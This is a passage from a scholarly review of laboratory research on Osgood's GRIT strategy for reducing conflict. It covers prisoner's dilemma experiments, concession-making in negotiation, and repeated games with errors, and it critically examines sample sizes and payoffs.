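Pilisuk and colleagues concluded that a unilateral initiative does not lead to lasting cooperation if the other player does not reciprocate quickly, but that somebody has to go first, because two players seldom take the initiative at the same time. This fits poorly with Osgood's ninth rule, under which the initiator continues for a considerable period without a reply. The Mugwump pairs came closest to unanswered persistence, and they had not reached stable cooperation after 55 plays. But their initiators could not explain themselves, so the other player had to guess why they were being generous. One subject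 recalled that he had at first thought his partner stupid for letting him win, and only later realized that the partner was trying to get them both to disarm. Epstein's shock experiment had also raised the worry that the victim would seem foolish, but in this case the victim's persistence eventually changed the other player's mind.

Santa Barbara found a similar mixture in the 1972 thesis on real pairs. Pairs that reached a high level of cooperation followed a "cautious trust" strategy, which combined cooperative signals with firmness.

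Neither study can show that a gesture causes cooperation, because the players chose their own moves. Randomly matched partners ended up behaving alike, so Pilisuk and colleagues ruled out the simplest rival explanation, that each player has a fixed inclination to cooperate or not. They could not rule out that people differ in how they react to their partner's moves. They recommended testing this with an accomplice or with false feedback about the other player's moves.

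### Conciliation, inspection and surprise attack

Pilisuk and Paul Skolnick ran the first direct test of GRIT in 1968. Their programmed opponent was either conciliatory or merely matched the subject's moves, and it either announced its moves honestly in advance or gave no notice. Crossing the two factors was a good design because it separates the effect of the announcements from the effect of the moves. Most later experimenters did not do this.

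The notice had to be honest because opponents can also lie. In the 1965 game, a player could signal peaceful intent only by giving up money, but Pilisuk and colleagues mentioned that they were working on a version in which players could signal through inspections at no cost. Zahedzadeh (2013), writing on communication in trust games, reports that Pilisuk and others found in 1967 that a chance to communicate does not necessarily raise cooperation, because players can use it to deceive. For example, a player can open his books selectively, or invite an inspection and then rearm.

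Pilisuk (1984), in *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, describes more complex versions of the game in which a player could ask to inspect the other's level of armament before the move that decided the payoffs, and the other could refuse. Players could also launch a "sudden death" surprise attack. They used inspections to communicate but also to deceive, and they attacked out of fear of the other player even when the attack had virtually no chance of success.

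Those attacks support Osgood's diagnosis, since the players had nothing to gain and, according to Pilisuk, attacked out of fear. But Osgood's first rule depends on deterrence. The initiator can take small risks because the other side knows that an attack would fail or bring disaster on itself. Players who attack when an attack is nearly hopeless are not behaving as deterrence requires. In a game played for small sums, though, they may have attacked out of curiosity or a wish to end the session dramatically.

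Pilisuk repeated two of the conditions with a programmed opponent that either matched the subject or followed a conciliatory strategy. Both strategies moved subjects markedly toward mutual disarmament. This result is encouraging for an initiator, but it does not favor GRIT over plain copying. In a game where both players start fully armed, a matching opponent can succeed only if the subject makes the first conciliatory move, which subjects evidently did often enough.

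### Lindskold's three blocks

Svenn Lindskold, a social psychologist at Ohio University, carried out the longest series of experiments on GRIT and reviewed the laboratory evidence for it in 1978. He mostly returned to the two-choice prisoner's dilemma, which ruled out graduated steps but let him closely control what the opponent said and when.

In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, Lindskold and Collins (1978) compared GRIT with three other programmed strategies. Thirty-two groups and 32 individuals each played 30 rounds against one of the four. The GRIT opponent made a general statement of intent, announced its specific choices, and retaliated to some extent when the subject exploited it. The competitive opponent made deceptive announcements, the tit-for-tat opponent sent no messages, and the fourth opponent served as a control.

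The deceitful opponent is a useful addition because he makes promises and breaks them. A subject who cooperated whenever he heard friendly words would cooperate with him as readily as with the GRIT opponent, at least until he noticed the deceit. The comparison with the silent tit-for-tat opponent is harder to interpret, because he moves differently from the GRIT opponent and announces neither a policy nor his choices. If subjects cooperate more with GRIT, any of these differences could be the reason.

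A typical Lindskold experiment had three blocks of ten rounds. The simulated opponent cooperated half the time in the first block, followed the strategy being tested in the second, and always cooperated in the third.

With Deutsch's payoffs, for example, if the opponent cooperates in five of ten rounds regardless of what the subject does, a subject who always defects earns 50 points and one who always cooperates loses 50. The subject learns from these rounds that defecting is profitable and that the opponent does not respond to him. The tested strategy then has to overcome what he has learned, although a short run of erratic play is far milder than the hostility Osgood had in mind.

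In the third block the opponent cooperates whatever the subject does. The subject can then earn twice as much by defecting throughout as by cooperating. Anyone who keeps cooperating gives up money, at least once he realizes that the opponent has stopped retaliating. Differences between the groups in this block must come from what happened in the second block, so the third measures whether cooperation lasts. But it also tempts subjects to exploit the opponent, and differences between strategies may shrink because the opponent no longer uses them.

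In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983) used this design to test whether GRIT works on people who are not inclined to cooperate. They classified 87 subjects as cooperators or competitors. In the second block, the opponent followed GRIT, played tit-for-tat, or cooperated in every round. Both groups responded cooperatively to GRIT but not to the other two strategies.

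Surprisingly, even the cooperators did not respond to tit-for-tat, which had drawn more cooperation than a real partner did in five of Keiffer and Deutsch's games. The length of the block may explain part of the difference. Keiffer and Deutsch's subjects played 30 rounds with a tit-for-tat partner, and in the standard matrix their cooperation rose as play went on. Lindskold's subjects played ten, just after ten rounds with an opponent whose moves did not depend on theirs.

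A subject in that position has to work out that the opponent has started copying him. A random opponent matches the subject's previous move half the time, so he will match it five times in a row once in 32 tries. A careful subject would therefore need about half of the second block to be reasonably sure that anything had changed. The GRIT opponent announced a change of policy at the start. The 1983 result may show that conciliation works better than copying, or it may show that people respond faster to a policy that has been explained to them. The second finding would also be useful to a government that wants to end an arms race, but it concerns communication, and a tit-for-tat player could explain his policy just as easily.

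Keiffer and Deutsch had argued that rewarding a player regardless of his conduct strengthens whatever inclination he began with. If so, competitors should have exploited the opponent who always cooperated, and they did fail to cooperate with him. GRIT drew a different response from them because it has something unconditional cooperation lacks, perhaps the stated intention or the retaliation.

### Retaliation before and during conciliation

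The 1976 experiment by Lindskold and colleagues looked at the retaliation in Osgood's proposal. Its early result seemed to support measured retaliation as preparation for conciliation, but two other results weaken that support.

The advantage of equal retaliation disappeared after the first block. Lindskold and colleagues suggested this happened because the simulated opponent kept sending honest promises and never answered exploitation with a competitive choice. If they are right, a reputation for firmness fades once the other side finds that it can take advantage without consequences. That would favor retaliating during the conciliatory phase as well as before it, as the 1978 GRIT opponent did.

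Promises from an opponent who had not retaliated at all were also not significantly less effective than promises from the one who had retaliated equally. This is close to Deutsch's finding that an accomplice who protected himself without hitting back drew the most cooperation. The evidence is weak, though, because the sixty women were divided into four conditions, with about 15 in each. With groups of that size, the usual 5 per cent test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about as large as the standard deviation, the typical spread among subjects. Equal retaliation could therefore have been moderately better than none without the experiment showing it.

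The evidence shows only that measured retaliation before conciliation had an early, temporary benefit over retaliation that was too small or too large. It does not give an initiator reason to provoke a conflict in order to look firm.

### Turning a hostile relationship around, and back

Osgood designed his plan for parties with a record of enmity, which ten rounds of half-hearted play do not create. In *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates*, Lindskold, Betz and Walters (1986) deliberately increased the hostility. Across two studies, 200 subjects played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a simulated opponent who could send messages.

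In the first study, the opponent began by intensifying the conflict in one of four ways: he ignored the subject's behavior for a long time, never cooperated, responded more quickly to the subject's competition than to the subject's cooperation, or used threats to force the subject to cooperate and then exploited him. The opponent then began a program of carefully communicated conciliation. Subjects in all four conditions cooperated significantly more once it started.

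The fourth condition is the hardest test, since the opponent had already used words to set a trap. Subjects still responded, which suggests that conciliation can still have some effect after an opponent has been dishonest. But these subjects had known the opponent for minutes and had lost only points or small change. When a government breaks a treaty, its rival's officials have personal and professional reasons to disbelieve it afterwards.

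In the second study the opponent provoked the subjects with threats, insults or challenges, then became conciliatory, and the subjects cooperated in every case. When he went back to competing without announcing it, the subjects became highly competitive again. Lindskold and colleagues related this to what Deutsch had called a crude law of social relations, roughly that cooperative or competitive behavior produces relationships of the same kind. They argued that where two parties depend on each other, either kind of relationship can change quickly when one party clearly acts out of character.

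The second half of that experiment suggests that conciliation did not change the subjects' view of the opponent very deeply, since the goodwill it created could vanish in a few rounds. They were responding to his current behavior. Osgood believed that voluntary reciprocation would make the other side more conciliatory in general, so that trust built on small matters would carry over to larger ones. On the 1986 evidence, an initiator gets cooperation only as long as he keeps cooperating, and a single lapse, perhaps after a change of government, could undo most of what he gained.

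Both studies also introduced the friendly words and the friendly moves together. The rise in cooperation is real, but it belongs to the package.

### What the announcements add

Osgood's rules call for both a general statement of intent and advance notice of each step. In another 1986 study, Lindskold's group separated the two and found that the general statement was necessary and sufficient for GRIT's effect in their game. The notices of specific moves were ineffective.

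This makes sense for the prisoner's dilemma. Once a subject knows the opponent's policy, an announcement that he will cooperate in round 14 adds almost nothing, because the subject will see the move seconds later and can read it only one way. In arms control, by contrast, a troop withdrawal may look like a routine rotation, and the other side's intelligence service may need months to confirm it. Osgood wanted advance notice because it would shape how the opponent interpreted ambiguous acts. The 1986 finding shows that notice is redundant when acts are clear and immediately visible, but it is not a reason to drop his sixth rule when they aren't.

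The finding also makes the comparison with silent tit-for-tat look less fair. If the general statement produces the effect, a strategy tested without one is at a severe disadvantage.

In *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma* (1991), Betz had 40 men and 40 women play a prisoner's dilemma with six levels of cooperation, which the instructions described as an arms race. The simulated opponent used either GRIT or tit-for-tat, and with each strategy it either communicated or did not. This made four conditions, with 20 subjects in each if Betz divided them evenly.

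GRIT drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat overall, and GRIT with communication drew more than any of the other three conditions. Because GRIT with communication did better than tit-for-tat with communication, communication alone does not explain GRIT's advantage. GRIT did less well without communication, so its moves alone do not explain the advantage either. GRIT seems to work best when it combines moves and communication, as Osgood thought.

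Betz's result answers the most serious objection to the earlier experiments, though the sample was small. However, the messages presumably had to fit the strategy. A GRIT player can promise peaceful steps, whereas an honest tit-for-tat player has to promise retaliation along with cooperation, and Osgood's fifth rule predicts that the threat will undermine the promise. In that case, GRIT's advantage would still come partly from its friendlier messages.

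In the same experiment, subjects exploited the GRIT opponent more often than the tit-for-tat opponent. This matches the ten-round example in the opening section, in which a single early defection gained more against the forgiving strategy. Explicit communication reduced the deception subjects used against the GRIT opponent, and Betz suggested that more communication might reduce exploitation further, or that the strategy might need changing.

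It also shows a limit of these experiments, which usually rank strategies by how much cooperation they draw from the subject. That measure suits a peace researcher, but a defence minister would also want to know how the initiator did. If a strategy draws both more cooperation and more exploitation, its ranking by the initiator's results depends on the payoffs, particularly the loss from being exploited while disarmed. With Deutsch's payoffs, the initiator gets 30 points less in an exploited round than under mutual cooperation, and gains 20 points each time a round changes from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. He therefore needs at least two such changes to make up for one exploited round. In an arms race the loss might be far greater.

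A 1995 experiment tested whether adding tit-for-tat would improve GRIT by making it tougher. The 120 subjects played the six-choice game with several levels of communication, and the combined strategy had no advantage over standard GRIT. This does not prove that firmness is useless, because a laboratory GRIT player already retaliates to some extent, and the two programs may have behaved much alike for most of the session. After reviewing laboratory and international evidence, Patchen (1987) had recommended something close to the combination in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, pairing general reciprocity with unilateral initiatives to break deadlocks.

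### Small samples and an honest script

Lindskold and Collins had eight groups and eight individuals for each strategy, and the 1983 experiment had 14 or 15 people for each combination of strategy and personality. Samples this small can reveal only large effects. Lindskold's group also tested how the order of moves matters, using 96 subjects in 1979. In 1981 it used 48 subjects to test whether it is better to say "I will cooperate" or "if you cooperate, I will", which bears directly on Osgood's claim that an invitation works better than a demand. With at most 24 people for each wording, the 1981 experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations, though a gap half that size would still matter to a diplomat.

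Small samples also tend to exaggerate the published positive results when only large differences reach significance. The pattern across Lindskold's experiments is more persuasive than any one of them, because GRIT kept doing well against erratic, competitive and abusive openings. But his group designed the script, the messages and the rival strategies each time, so a choice that happened to favor GRIT, such as comparing it with a tit-for-tat strategy that sent no messages, could carry over from one study to the next. Betz worked with Lindskold on the 1986 studies before running his own at Kent State University, so his work is not a fully independent check. Pilisuk worked in a different laboratory, and in his 1984 game the matching and conciliatory opponents were both markedly effective.

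All these experimenters also decided in advance whether the opponent would keep its promises. Apart from the deliberately deceitful ones, the opponents kept them, and the subject could verify each promise within the same round. A subject could see ten promises kept in a few minutes, so early doubts gave way to evidence much faster than they could between states. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to an honest initiator whose honesty soon becomes obvious. They do not measure how many people would believe an initiator whose honesty took years to confirm, or how often a dishonest one would get away with the same announcement.

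A subject in the prisoner's dilemma sees the payoffs for both players, so he knows that the other gains by exploiting him. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) argued that the nuclear arms race may have been closer to a "perceptual dilemma", in which the trouble comes from the two sides' differing perceptions of how each values the possible outcomes. If he was right, experiments with this game left out the error that Osgood most wanted to correct, a mistaken belief about what the other side wants.

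## Experiments on offers and concessions in negotiation

In a prisoner's dilemma, the players know each other's payoffs but have to guess each other's moves, whereas negotiators state what they would accept and hide what the outcome is worth to them. Lawler (1992), in *Power Processes in Bargaining*, distinguishes tacit bargaining, in which the parties manoeuvre from a distance without agreeing to negotiate, from explicit bargaining, in which they exchange offers in search of a settlement. An arms race is mostly tacit bargaining, but a successful initiative may lead the parties to negotiate explicitly, and making a concession then means changing an offer.

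### The case for toughness

The psychologist Sidney Siegel and the economist Lawrence Fouraker proposed level-of-aspiration theory in 1960. It predicts that generosity hurts a bargainer. According to the theory, as MacMurray and Lawler describe it in *Level-of-Aspiration Theory and Initial Stance in Bargaining* (1986), people concede less when they aim higher, and they aim lower when they meet a tough opponent. If the theory is right, an initiator who follows Osgood's advice encourages the other side to hold out for more.

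Fred Iklé and Nathan Leites of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, thought that something similar happens in diplomacy. Their *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities* (1961) cites an experiment by Siegel and Fouraker in which a seller made 14 bids that the buyer could not accept, the buyer made only seven that the seller could not accept, and the seller won much the larger share. One seller's success is weak evidence, but it illustrates their argument that extreme offers can change what deal the other side expects.

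They also point out that a concession may give up nothing. Suppose two governments are negotiating the number of inspections in a disarmament treaty. One wants many inspections and thinks the other might accept as many as 21, but asks for 23. If it comes down to 21, it makes what Iklé and Leites call a sham concession, because it never expected to get 23. If it then comes down to 18, the concession is genuine. The other side cannot easily tell the two apart, and it may discount even a genuine offer because an adversary made it.

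Genuine concessions carry a different risk. According to Iklé and Leites, a country defending the status quo often starts at the least it would accept, so it can concede only by lowering its minimum. People later remember the old minimum as an opening position. Osgood's rule against taking larger steps before the other side responds limits this damage but does not prevent it.

### What an unanswered concession costs

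Conceding first can lose money even if it leaves the other side's aspirations unchanged. Suppose a seller asks for 28 and a buyer offers 12. If they match each other's concessions from there, they meet at 20. If the seller first lowers his price by 4 and the buyer doesn't concede in return, they start matching from 24 and 12 and meet at 18. The seller loses 2, half of what he conceded, because the buyer matches every concession except the first.

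In MacMurray and Lawler's experiment, 84 people each negotiated to buy iron ore for an imaginary country from a programmed seller. The buyer's offer started at $5 a ton and the seller's at $12. Over the first four rounds, the seller lowered his price by a total of either $1 (the tough seller) or $3 (the soft seller), and from then on he matched the buyer's concessions. By their next-to-last offer, buyers had raised their price by $2.99 against the tough seller and $2.48 against the soft one.

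MacMurray and Lawler count this as support for the theory, but buyers could have produced the same result by matching concessions, without lowering their aspirations. After four rounds the tough seller was at $11 and his buyers averaged $6.11, while the soft seller was at $9 and his buyers averaged $6.76. If buyers and sellers had then matched each other's concessions until they met, the buyers would have raised their offers by $3.56 and $2.88 in total, a larger difference than the experiment found.

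During the first four rounds, buyers conceded more to the soft seller ($1.76) than to the tough one ($1.11), as Osgood would have expected. But the soft seller had conceded $3 and the tough seller only $1, so buyers conceded about $0.59 for each dollar from the soft seller and $1.11 for each dollar from the tough one.

MacMurray and Lawler also varied the order of the early concessions. Sellers who conceded in the first two rounds and then stopped got $1.71 from buyers in the opening phase, compared with $1.30 for sellers who conceded evenly or late. Buyers saw the sellers who stopped early as firmer but less reasonable, and the advantage had disappeared by the end.

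In ordinary negotiations, according to *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*, the parties typically match concessions that shrink as they approach agreement. Osgood recommended the opposite order, with steps that grow as the other side reciprocates. Shrinking concessions suggest that a bargainer is near his limit, and growing ones suggest that he has more to give. A seller would not want to give that impression, but it suits an initiator who wants the other side to expect more cooperation if it reciprocates, as long as he can make clear that the next step depends on the reply.

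### Matching and the risk of no deal

Toughness also raises the risk that the other side will walk away. MacMurray and Lawler cite two 1975 papers by the psychologists S. S. Komorita and James Esser as support for matching the other side's concessions. In one, delaying concessions made a breakdown more likely. But these early experiments had only 16 to 24 people in each condition, and the participants exchanged only numbers. A later experiment found no significant difference between matching concessions in full and conceding a fifth as much.

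*A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023) reports a larger and more realistic test. In an online chat, 173 people in Germany each negotiated to buy a factory from a seller whom the experimenter played from a script. The buyer's offer stood at €11 million and the seller's at €31 million. The buyer could build a new factory for €30 million and the seller had another offer of €12 million, so any price in between was better for both than no deal. In each of up to six rounds, the seller answered the buyer's concession with one that was either equally large or a quarter of the size.

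The last two columns of the table are rough calculations that assume the buyer concedes in equal steps until the two offers meet. The seller's average gain is his gain over the €12 million alternative, multiplied by the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Seller's concession as a share of the buyer's | Deals | Ended without a deal | Price where offers meet | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
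| 100% throughout | 37 of 43 | 14% | €21.0m | €7.7m |
| 25% throughout | 14 of 44 | 68% | €27.0m | €4.8m |
| 25% for three rounds, then 100% | 29 of 43 | 33% | €23.3m | €7.6m |
| 100% for three rounds, then 25% | 30 of 43 | 30% | €23.3m | €7.9m |

A seller who was tough throughout would earn €6 million more per deal than one who matched, but about €3 million less per negotiation, because he reached a deal only 32 per cent of the time. He would have needed a deal more than 52 per cent of the time to earn more than the seller who matched.

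Mertes and colleagues measured the effect of strategy on breakdowns with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). V was 0.55 for constant toughness versus matching, 0.36 to 0.38 for constant toughness versus the mixed strategies, and 0.20 to 0.22 for the mixed strategies versus matching. The smallest effects are uncertain. Mertes and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction. In a two-tailed test, the difference between matching and the seller who turned tough would not be significant at the 5 per cent level.

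Breakdowns would probably be less frequent in negotiations with real stakes. Every participant received €15 regardless of the outcome, so no one lost money by refusing a profitable offer. The seller also stated his own concession next to the buyer's in every round, which made a stingy reply hard to overlook. The ranking of the strategies is more credible than the figure of 68 per cent.

Mertes and colleagues concluded that buyers refused because they were getting too little, not because the seller had broken a norm of reciprocity. They based this on the two mixed strategies, in which sellers conceded similar amounts and negotiations broke down at almost the same rate, although buyers saw the seller who started tough as more competitive. But both sellers gave three stingy replies, so both broke the norm. With 43 people in each group, the data are also compatible with a true difference in breakdown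 rates of nearly 20 percentage points in either direction.

Constant toughness also made buyers angrier and more likely to think the seller did not want an agreement. Buyers who felt this way broke off negotiations more often. Mertes and colleagues therefore suggest that hard bargainers repeat that they want a deal. They did not test this, but it fits Lindskold's finding that a general statement of intent accounted for GRIT's effect in his game.

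### Starting tough and softening

Negotiators have long opened harshly so that later moderation looks generous. Hilty and Carnevale studied this tactic in *Black-Hat/White-Hat Strategy in Bilateral Negotiation* (1993), comparing shifts from tough to soft with shifts from soft to tough. The mixed strategies in the factory experiment allow the same comparison.

Buyers noticed when the seller changed his approach. After two rounds, those facing a tough seller scored 3.6 on a seven-point scale of doubt about his willingness to agree, compared with 2.2 for those whose seller was matching them. The two sellers then swapped approaches, and by the end the scores were 2.6 and 2.5. Buyers also became less angry at the seller who softened and angrier at the one who hardened. Mertes and colleagues see this as consistent with GRIT, since concessions from a previously tough opponent eased the tension.

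They also advise negotiators who mainly want a good price to start tough and then reciprocate. The figures in the table do not support a tough start, because the seller who softened earned no more on average than the one who matched from the beginning, and lost more than twice as many deals. The result is more useful to a party that already has a hostile record. That record need not ruin its chances if it changes course, though it would probably have done better without one.

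### A larger share or a better relationship

Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues (2014), in *Being tough or being nice?*, combined 34 studies of bargaining in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hard bargaining led to better economic results for the negotiator, while soft bargaining led to better socioemotional results, such as satisfaction and a good relationship. The socioemotional evidence is thinner, with 30 effect sizes compared with 135 for the economic results.

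Hard bargaining brought the largest economic gains when the negotiators could see each other, the opponent was male, the experimenter had told them to maximize their own results, and they knew the range of possible agreements. Soft bargainers did best economically when they accurately reciprocated the other side's concessions. This supports the reciprocal part of GRIT, but not the part in which the initiator keeps making concessions when the other side does not respond.

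Hüffmeier and colleagues also expected soft bargaining to do better when a breakdown was likely and costly, but it did not. This is a problem for Osgood's argument, since a breakdown between nuclear rivals could be catastrophic. However, negotiators in the laboratory lose only a few dollars when talks fail, so the finding is weak evidence of how people negotiate when the stakes are that high.

A hard bargainer's better average result may also depend on how researchers count failed negotiations. Mertes and colleagues note that many experimenters reward agreement or punish breakdown, which keeps breakdowns rare, and that many leave the failures out of their analysis. In the factory experiment, the consistently tough seller would gain €15 million and the one who matched €9 million if failures were left out, but the seller who matched does better when they are counted.

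### Bargainers who can do damage

A bargainer in Lawler's experiments could withhold a benefit without doing harm, unlike a player in Deutsch's game. Two subjects represented groups in conflict and exchanged offers without knowing each other's payoffs. In some experiments each could also destroy part of the other's resources in each round, up to a limit the experimenters set, such as 10 or 90 per cent. Boyle and Lawler (1991) tested GRIT in explicit bargaining of this kind, where the initiator can conciliate by improving his offer, refraining from damage, or both.

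Lawler's wider research bears on how much an initiator can safely give up. His theory of bilateral deterrence predicts that two equally strong parties will harm each other less as their capacity for harm grows, because each fears retaliation and expects fewer attacks. The rival conflict spiral theory predicts that this growth will increase both the temptation to attack and the fear of being attacked. Lawler reports more support for his theory. He also predicts more hostility when power is unequal, because the stronger party has less to fear and the weaker one expects an attack.

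If he is right, a large enough unilateral cut in weapons, unlike a better offer, could make both sides more aggressive by changing the balance of power. This supports Osgood's insistence on keeping the deterrent and is a reason to start with steps that do not change the balance.

Lawler also found that bargainers agreed more often when they had no good alternative. In his examples, 63 or 75 per cent reached agreement when each could expect only a poor deal elsewhere, compared with 13 or 19 per cent when each could expect a good one. Nuclear rivals cannot switch to another bargaining partner, so their position is more favorable to agreement in this respect than that of a typical buyer and seller.

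### Concessions that give more than they cost

When two parties bargain only over a price, whatever one gives up the other gains, so equal concessions cancel out and their only benefit is in reaching a deal. In Deutsch's game, by contrast, cooperation gave the other player 30 points for every 10 the cooperator gave up. Bargaining is closer to that game when the parties negotiate several issues and care about them to different degrees.

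Suppose governments A and B are negotiating over missiles and inspections. Winning on missiles is worth 10 points to A and 4 to B. Winning on inspections is worth 4 to A and 10 to B. A compromise on an issue gives each side half the points it would get for winning that issue.

| Settlement | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise on both issues | 7 | 7 |
| A gives way on inspections, compromise on missiles | 5 | 12 |
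| A gives way on inspections, B gives way on missiles | 10 | 10 |

If A starts from the double compromise and concedes on inspections, it loses 2 points and B gains 5. If B then makes a matching concession on missiles, both end up 3 points better off. If A had instead conceded 2 points on price, B would have gained only 2, and an equal concession in return would have put both back where they started.

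The gain depends on conceding the right issue. If A gave way on missiles instead, it would lose 5 points and B would gain only 2. A therefore has to know what B values, and B has to know which concession in return would lose it few points and gain A many. Osgood's advice to invite a reply without dictating its form helps, because B knows better than A how much it would lose by each concession. But if B takes the concession on inspections and gives nothing back, A is still left with 5 points instead of 7.

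In *GRIT as a Foundation for Integrative Bargaining* (1988), Lindskold and Han tested whether GRIT helps people find such trades. Sixty men each faced an opponent who followed GRIT, competed or stayed silent. They then negotiated over three commodities. Those who had faced the GRIT opponent reached the best joint agreement more often. A likely explanation is that negotiators find a trade only if they reveal which issues matter to them, and a suspicious negotiator keeps this to himself because the other side could use it to demand a higher price.

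The experiment is the most direct evidence that conciliation in a simple game can improve a later negotiation, as Osgood's theory requires. It fits less well with the 1986 experiment in which goodwill collapsed once the opponent resumed competing, though goodwill may last as long as nothing contradicts it. With 20 men in each condition, the experiment could reliably have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise in the share of best joint agreements from 30 to more than 70 per cent. The number of these agreements also does not show how the two sides divided the gains, or whether an initiator's own share would grow.

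## Repeated games for money, with errors and rising stakes

Since about 2005, economists and biologists have studied cooperation with methods that meet some of the objections to the GRIT experiments. They pay participants according to their results, usually match them with other real people, and let them play many games with changing partners so that participants learn what pays. These researchers seldom had Osgood's proposal in mind, but they have measured several things it depends on, such as how long the two sides expect to deal with each other and what happens after a misunderstanding.

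The best-known evidence for reciprocity in this field comes from computer programs rather than people. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Tit-for-tat, which Rapoport entered, won both tournaments that Axelrod described in publications between 1980 and 1984. But according to *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023), tit-for-tat's success depends on which other programs take part and how often moves go wrong. The tournaments also don't show how a person would respond to having their moves copied.

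### The chance of another round

Two players who know which round is the last have a reason to defect in it. If both expect that, they have a reason to defect in the round before, and so on back to the start. Rossetti and Hilbe report that people learn to defect early in games of two or four rounds, but in longer games they cooperate until three or four rounds before the end. In one online experiment, people played ten-round games with new partners over 20 days, and cooperation still stayed high until the eighth round.

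Experimenters remove the known ending by letting chance decide after each round whether there will be another. If the chance of another round is *δ*, the average game lasts 1/(1 − *δ*) rounds. With Deutsch's payoffs, a player who defects against tit-for-tat gains 10 points now and loses 30 in the next round, if there is one, so he should cooperate when 30*δ* > 10, or *δ* > 1/3. If the partner copies correctly only with probability *p*, the condition becomes 30*δ*(2*p* − 1) > 10. For a partner who copies correctly 80 per cent of the time, *δ* has to be above 0.56.

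In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of fixed length and found that the prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunism, much as theory predicts. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) pooled data from many such experiments and found that cooperation was more likely where it could be an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

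Many people nevertheless defect when cooperation could be an equilibrium. They may not understand the incentive, or may doubt that the other player will cooperate. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed that doubt. Their subjects knew they were playing a computer that would cooperate until they defected once and then defect for the rest of the game, a strategy called Grim. Mutual cooperation paid 75 points a round, mutual defection 30, and defecting against a cooperator 120. Cooperating throughout therefore earns 75/(1 − *δ*) points on average and defecting throughout earns 120 + 30*δ*/(1 − *δ*), so cooperating earns more when *δ* is above 0.5.

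Each subject played 24 games, four at each of six values of *δ*. The share who cooperated in the first round rose from 9.5 per cent when *δ* was 0.1 to 76 per cent when it was 0.7. Cooperation responded much more strongly to *δ* than in ordinary experiments with human opponents, so doubt about the other player evidently explains part of the defection in those experiments.

The subjects still made mistakes. They should have cooperated in the first round in a third of the games but did so in 48 per cent. More than half of them went back to cooperating at least once after defecting, although this computer never cooperated again once a subject had defected. Others began by cooperating and defected later, perhaps because they were trying to guess the last round.

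The result about doubt is the most useful one for an initiator. It fits Lindskold's finding that a general statement of intent produced GRIT's effect, because the other side learns from such a statement what policy it faces. However, Duffy and colleagues' subjects had no reason to suspect that the experimenters had misdescribed the computer, and a rival government's description of its own policy deserves less trust.

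Players also need less trust to cooperate first when they expect a longer game. Suppose that the other player either follows Grim or always defects. With Deutsch's payoffs, opening with cooperation is worthwhile if the chance that he follows Grim is at least (1 − *δ*)/(2*δ*). This threshold is 50 per cent when the average game lasts two rounds and about 6 per cent when it lasts ten.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

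If one of two cooperating tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the two start to take turns defecting, as in the ten-round example in the opening section, and only another mistake can end the pattern.

Biologists have proposed a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. After a mistake, both players defect once and then cooperate again. This strategy usually emerges in computer simulations of evolution, but Rossetti and Hilbe found little support for it in experiments. People mostly play some version of tit-for-tat, play Grim, or always defect. Rossetti and Hilbe suggest that win-stay, lose-shift hides a player's intentions, because the player returns to cooperating only after both sides have defected.

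*Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) describes the design of an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber. The 278 subjects, mostly students in the Boston area, could pay 2 units in each round to give the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on their group. Thirty units were worth a dollar. After each round, there was a seven in eight chance of another. The computer reversed one move in eight, and it told players when it had reversed their own move but not when it had reversed the other player's. At that rate, at least one move is reversed in 23 per cent of rounds, and about 12 per cent of eight-round games have no errors.

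When a gift was worth only 3 units, always defecting was the only equilibrium. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, report that subjects cooperated substantially more in the three other groups, where cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful players in those groups were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for the first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they went back to cooperating after punishing the other player. FORRT's catalogue of replications records one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which succeeded.

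A player who starts out trusting his partner should overlook one defection and be wary after two, because a single defection may be an accident. Suppose he is 90 per cent sure that his partner means to cooperate, and then sees him defect. A partner who means to cooperate defects by accident one time in eight, while a determined defector defects seven times in eight. The chance that the partner meant to cooperate falls from 90 to 56 per cent, so he probably still deserves another try. After a second defection in a row, it falls to about 16 per cent.

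People do not have to be kind to behave this way. After the main game, Dreber and colleagues had the same subjects divide $6 with a stranger and checked whether the generous ones had played differently. Generosity did not predict leniency in any group, and it predicted cooperation only in the group where cooperation was not an equilibrium. Most subjects said their own long-term earnings mattered more than helping their partner, doing the right thing or avoiding upsetting their partner. This is encouraging for an initiator, because even a calculating rival may have reason to be patient.

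These subjects knew exactly how often moves went wrong, which makes leniency much easier. A government that detects an apparent breach does not know how common innocent breaches are, and the other side can use that uncertainty to pass off a deliberate breach as a mistake. Errors also do more damage in some models than in the laboratory. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, a 2025 paper that simulates evolving players, any rate of error eliminates the advantage of repeated play for players who respond mechanically to the other's last move. Looking further back helps people in the laboratory tell a lapse from a habit, but in the model the damage persists even with longer memories.

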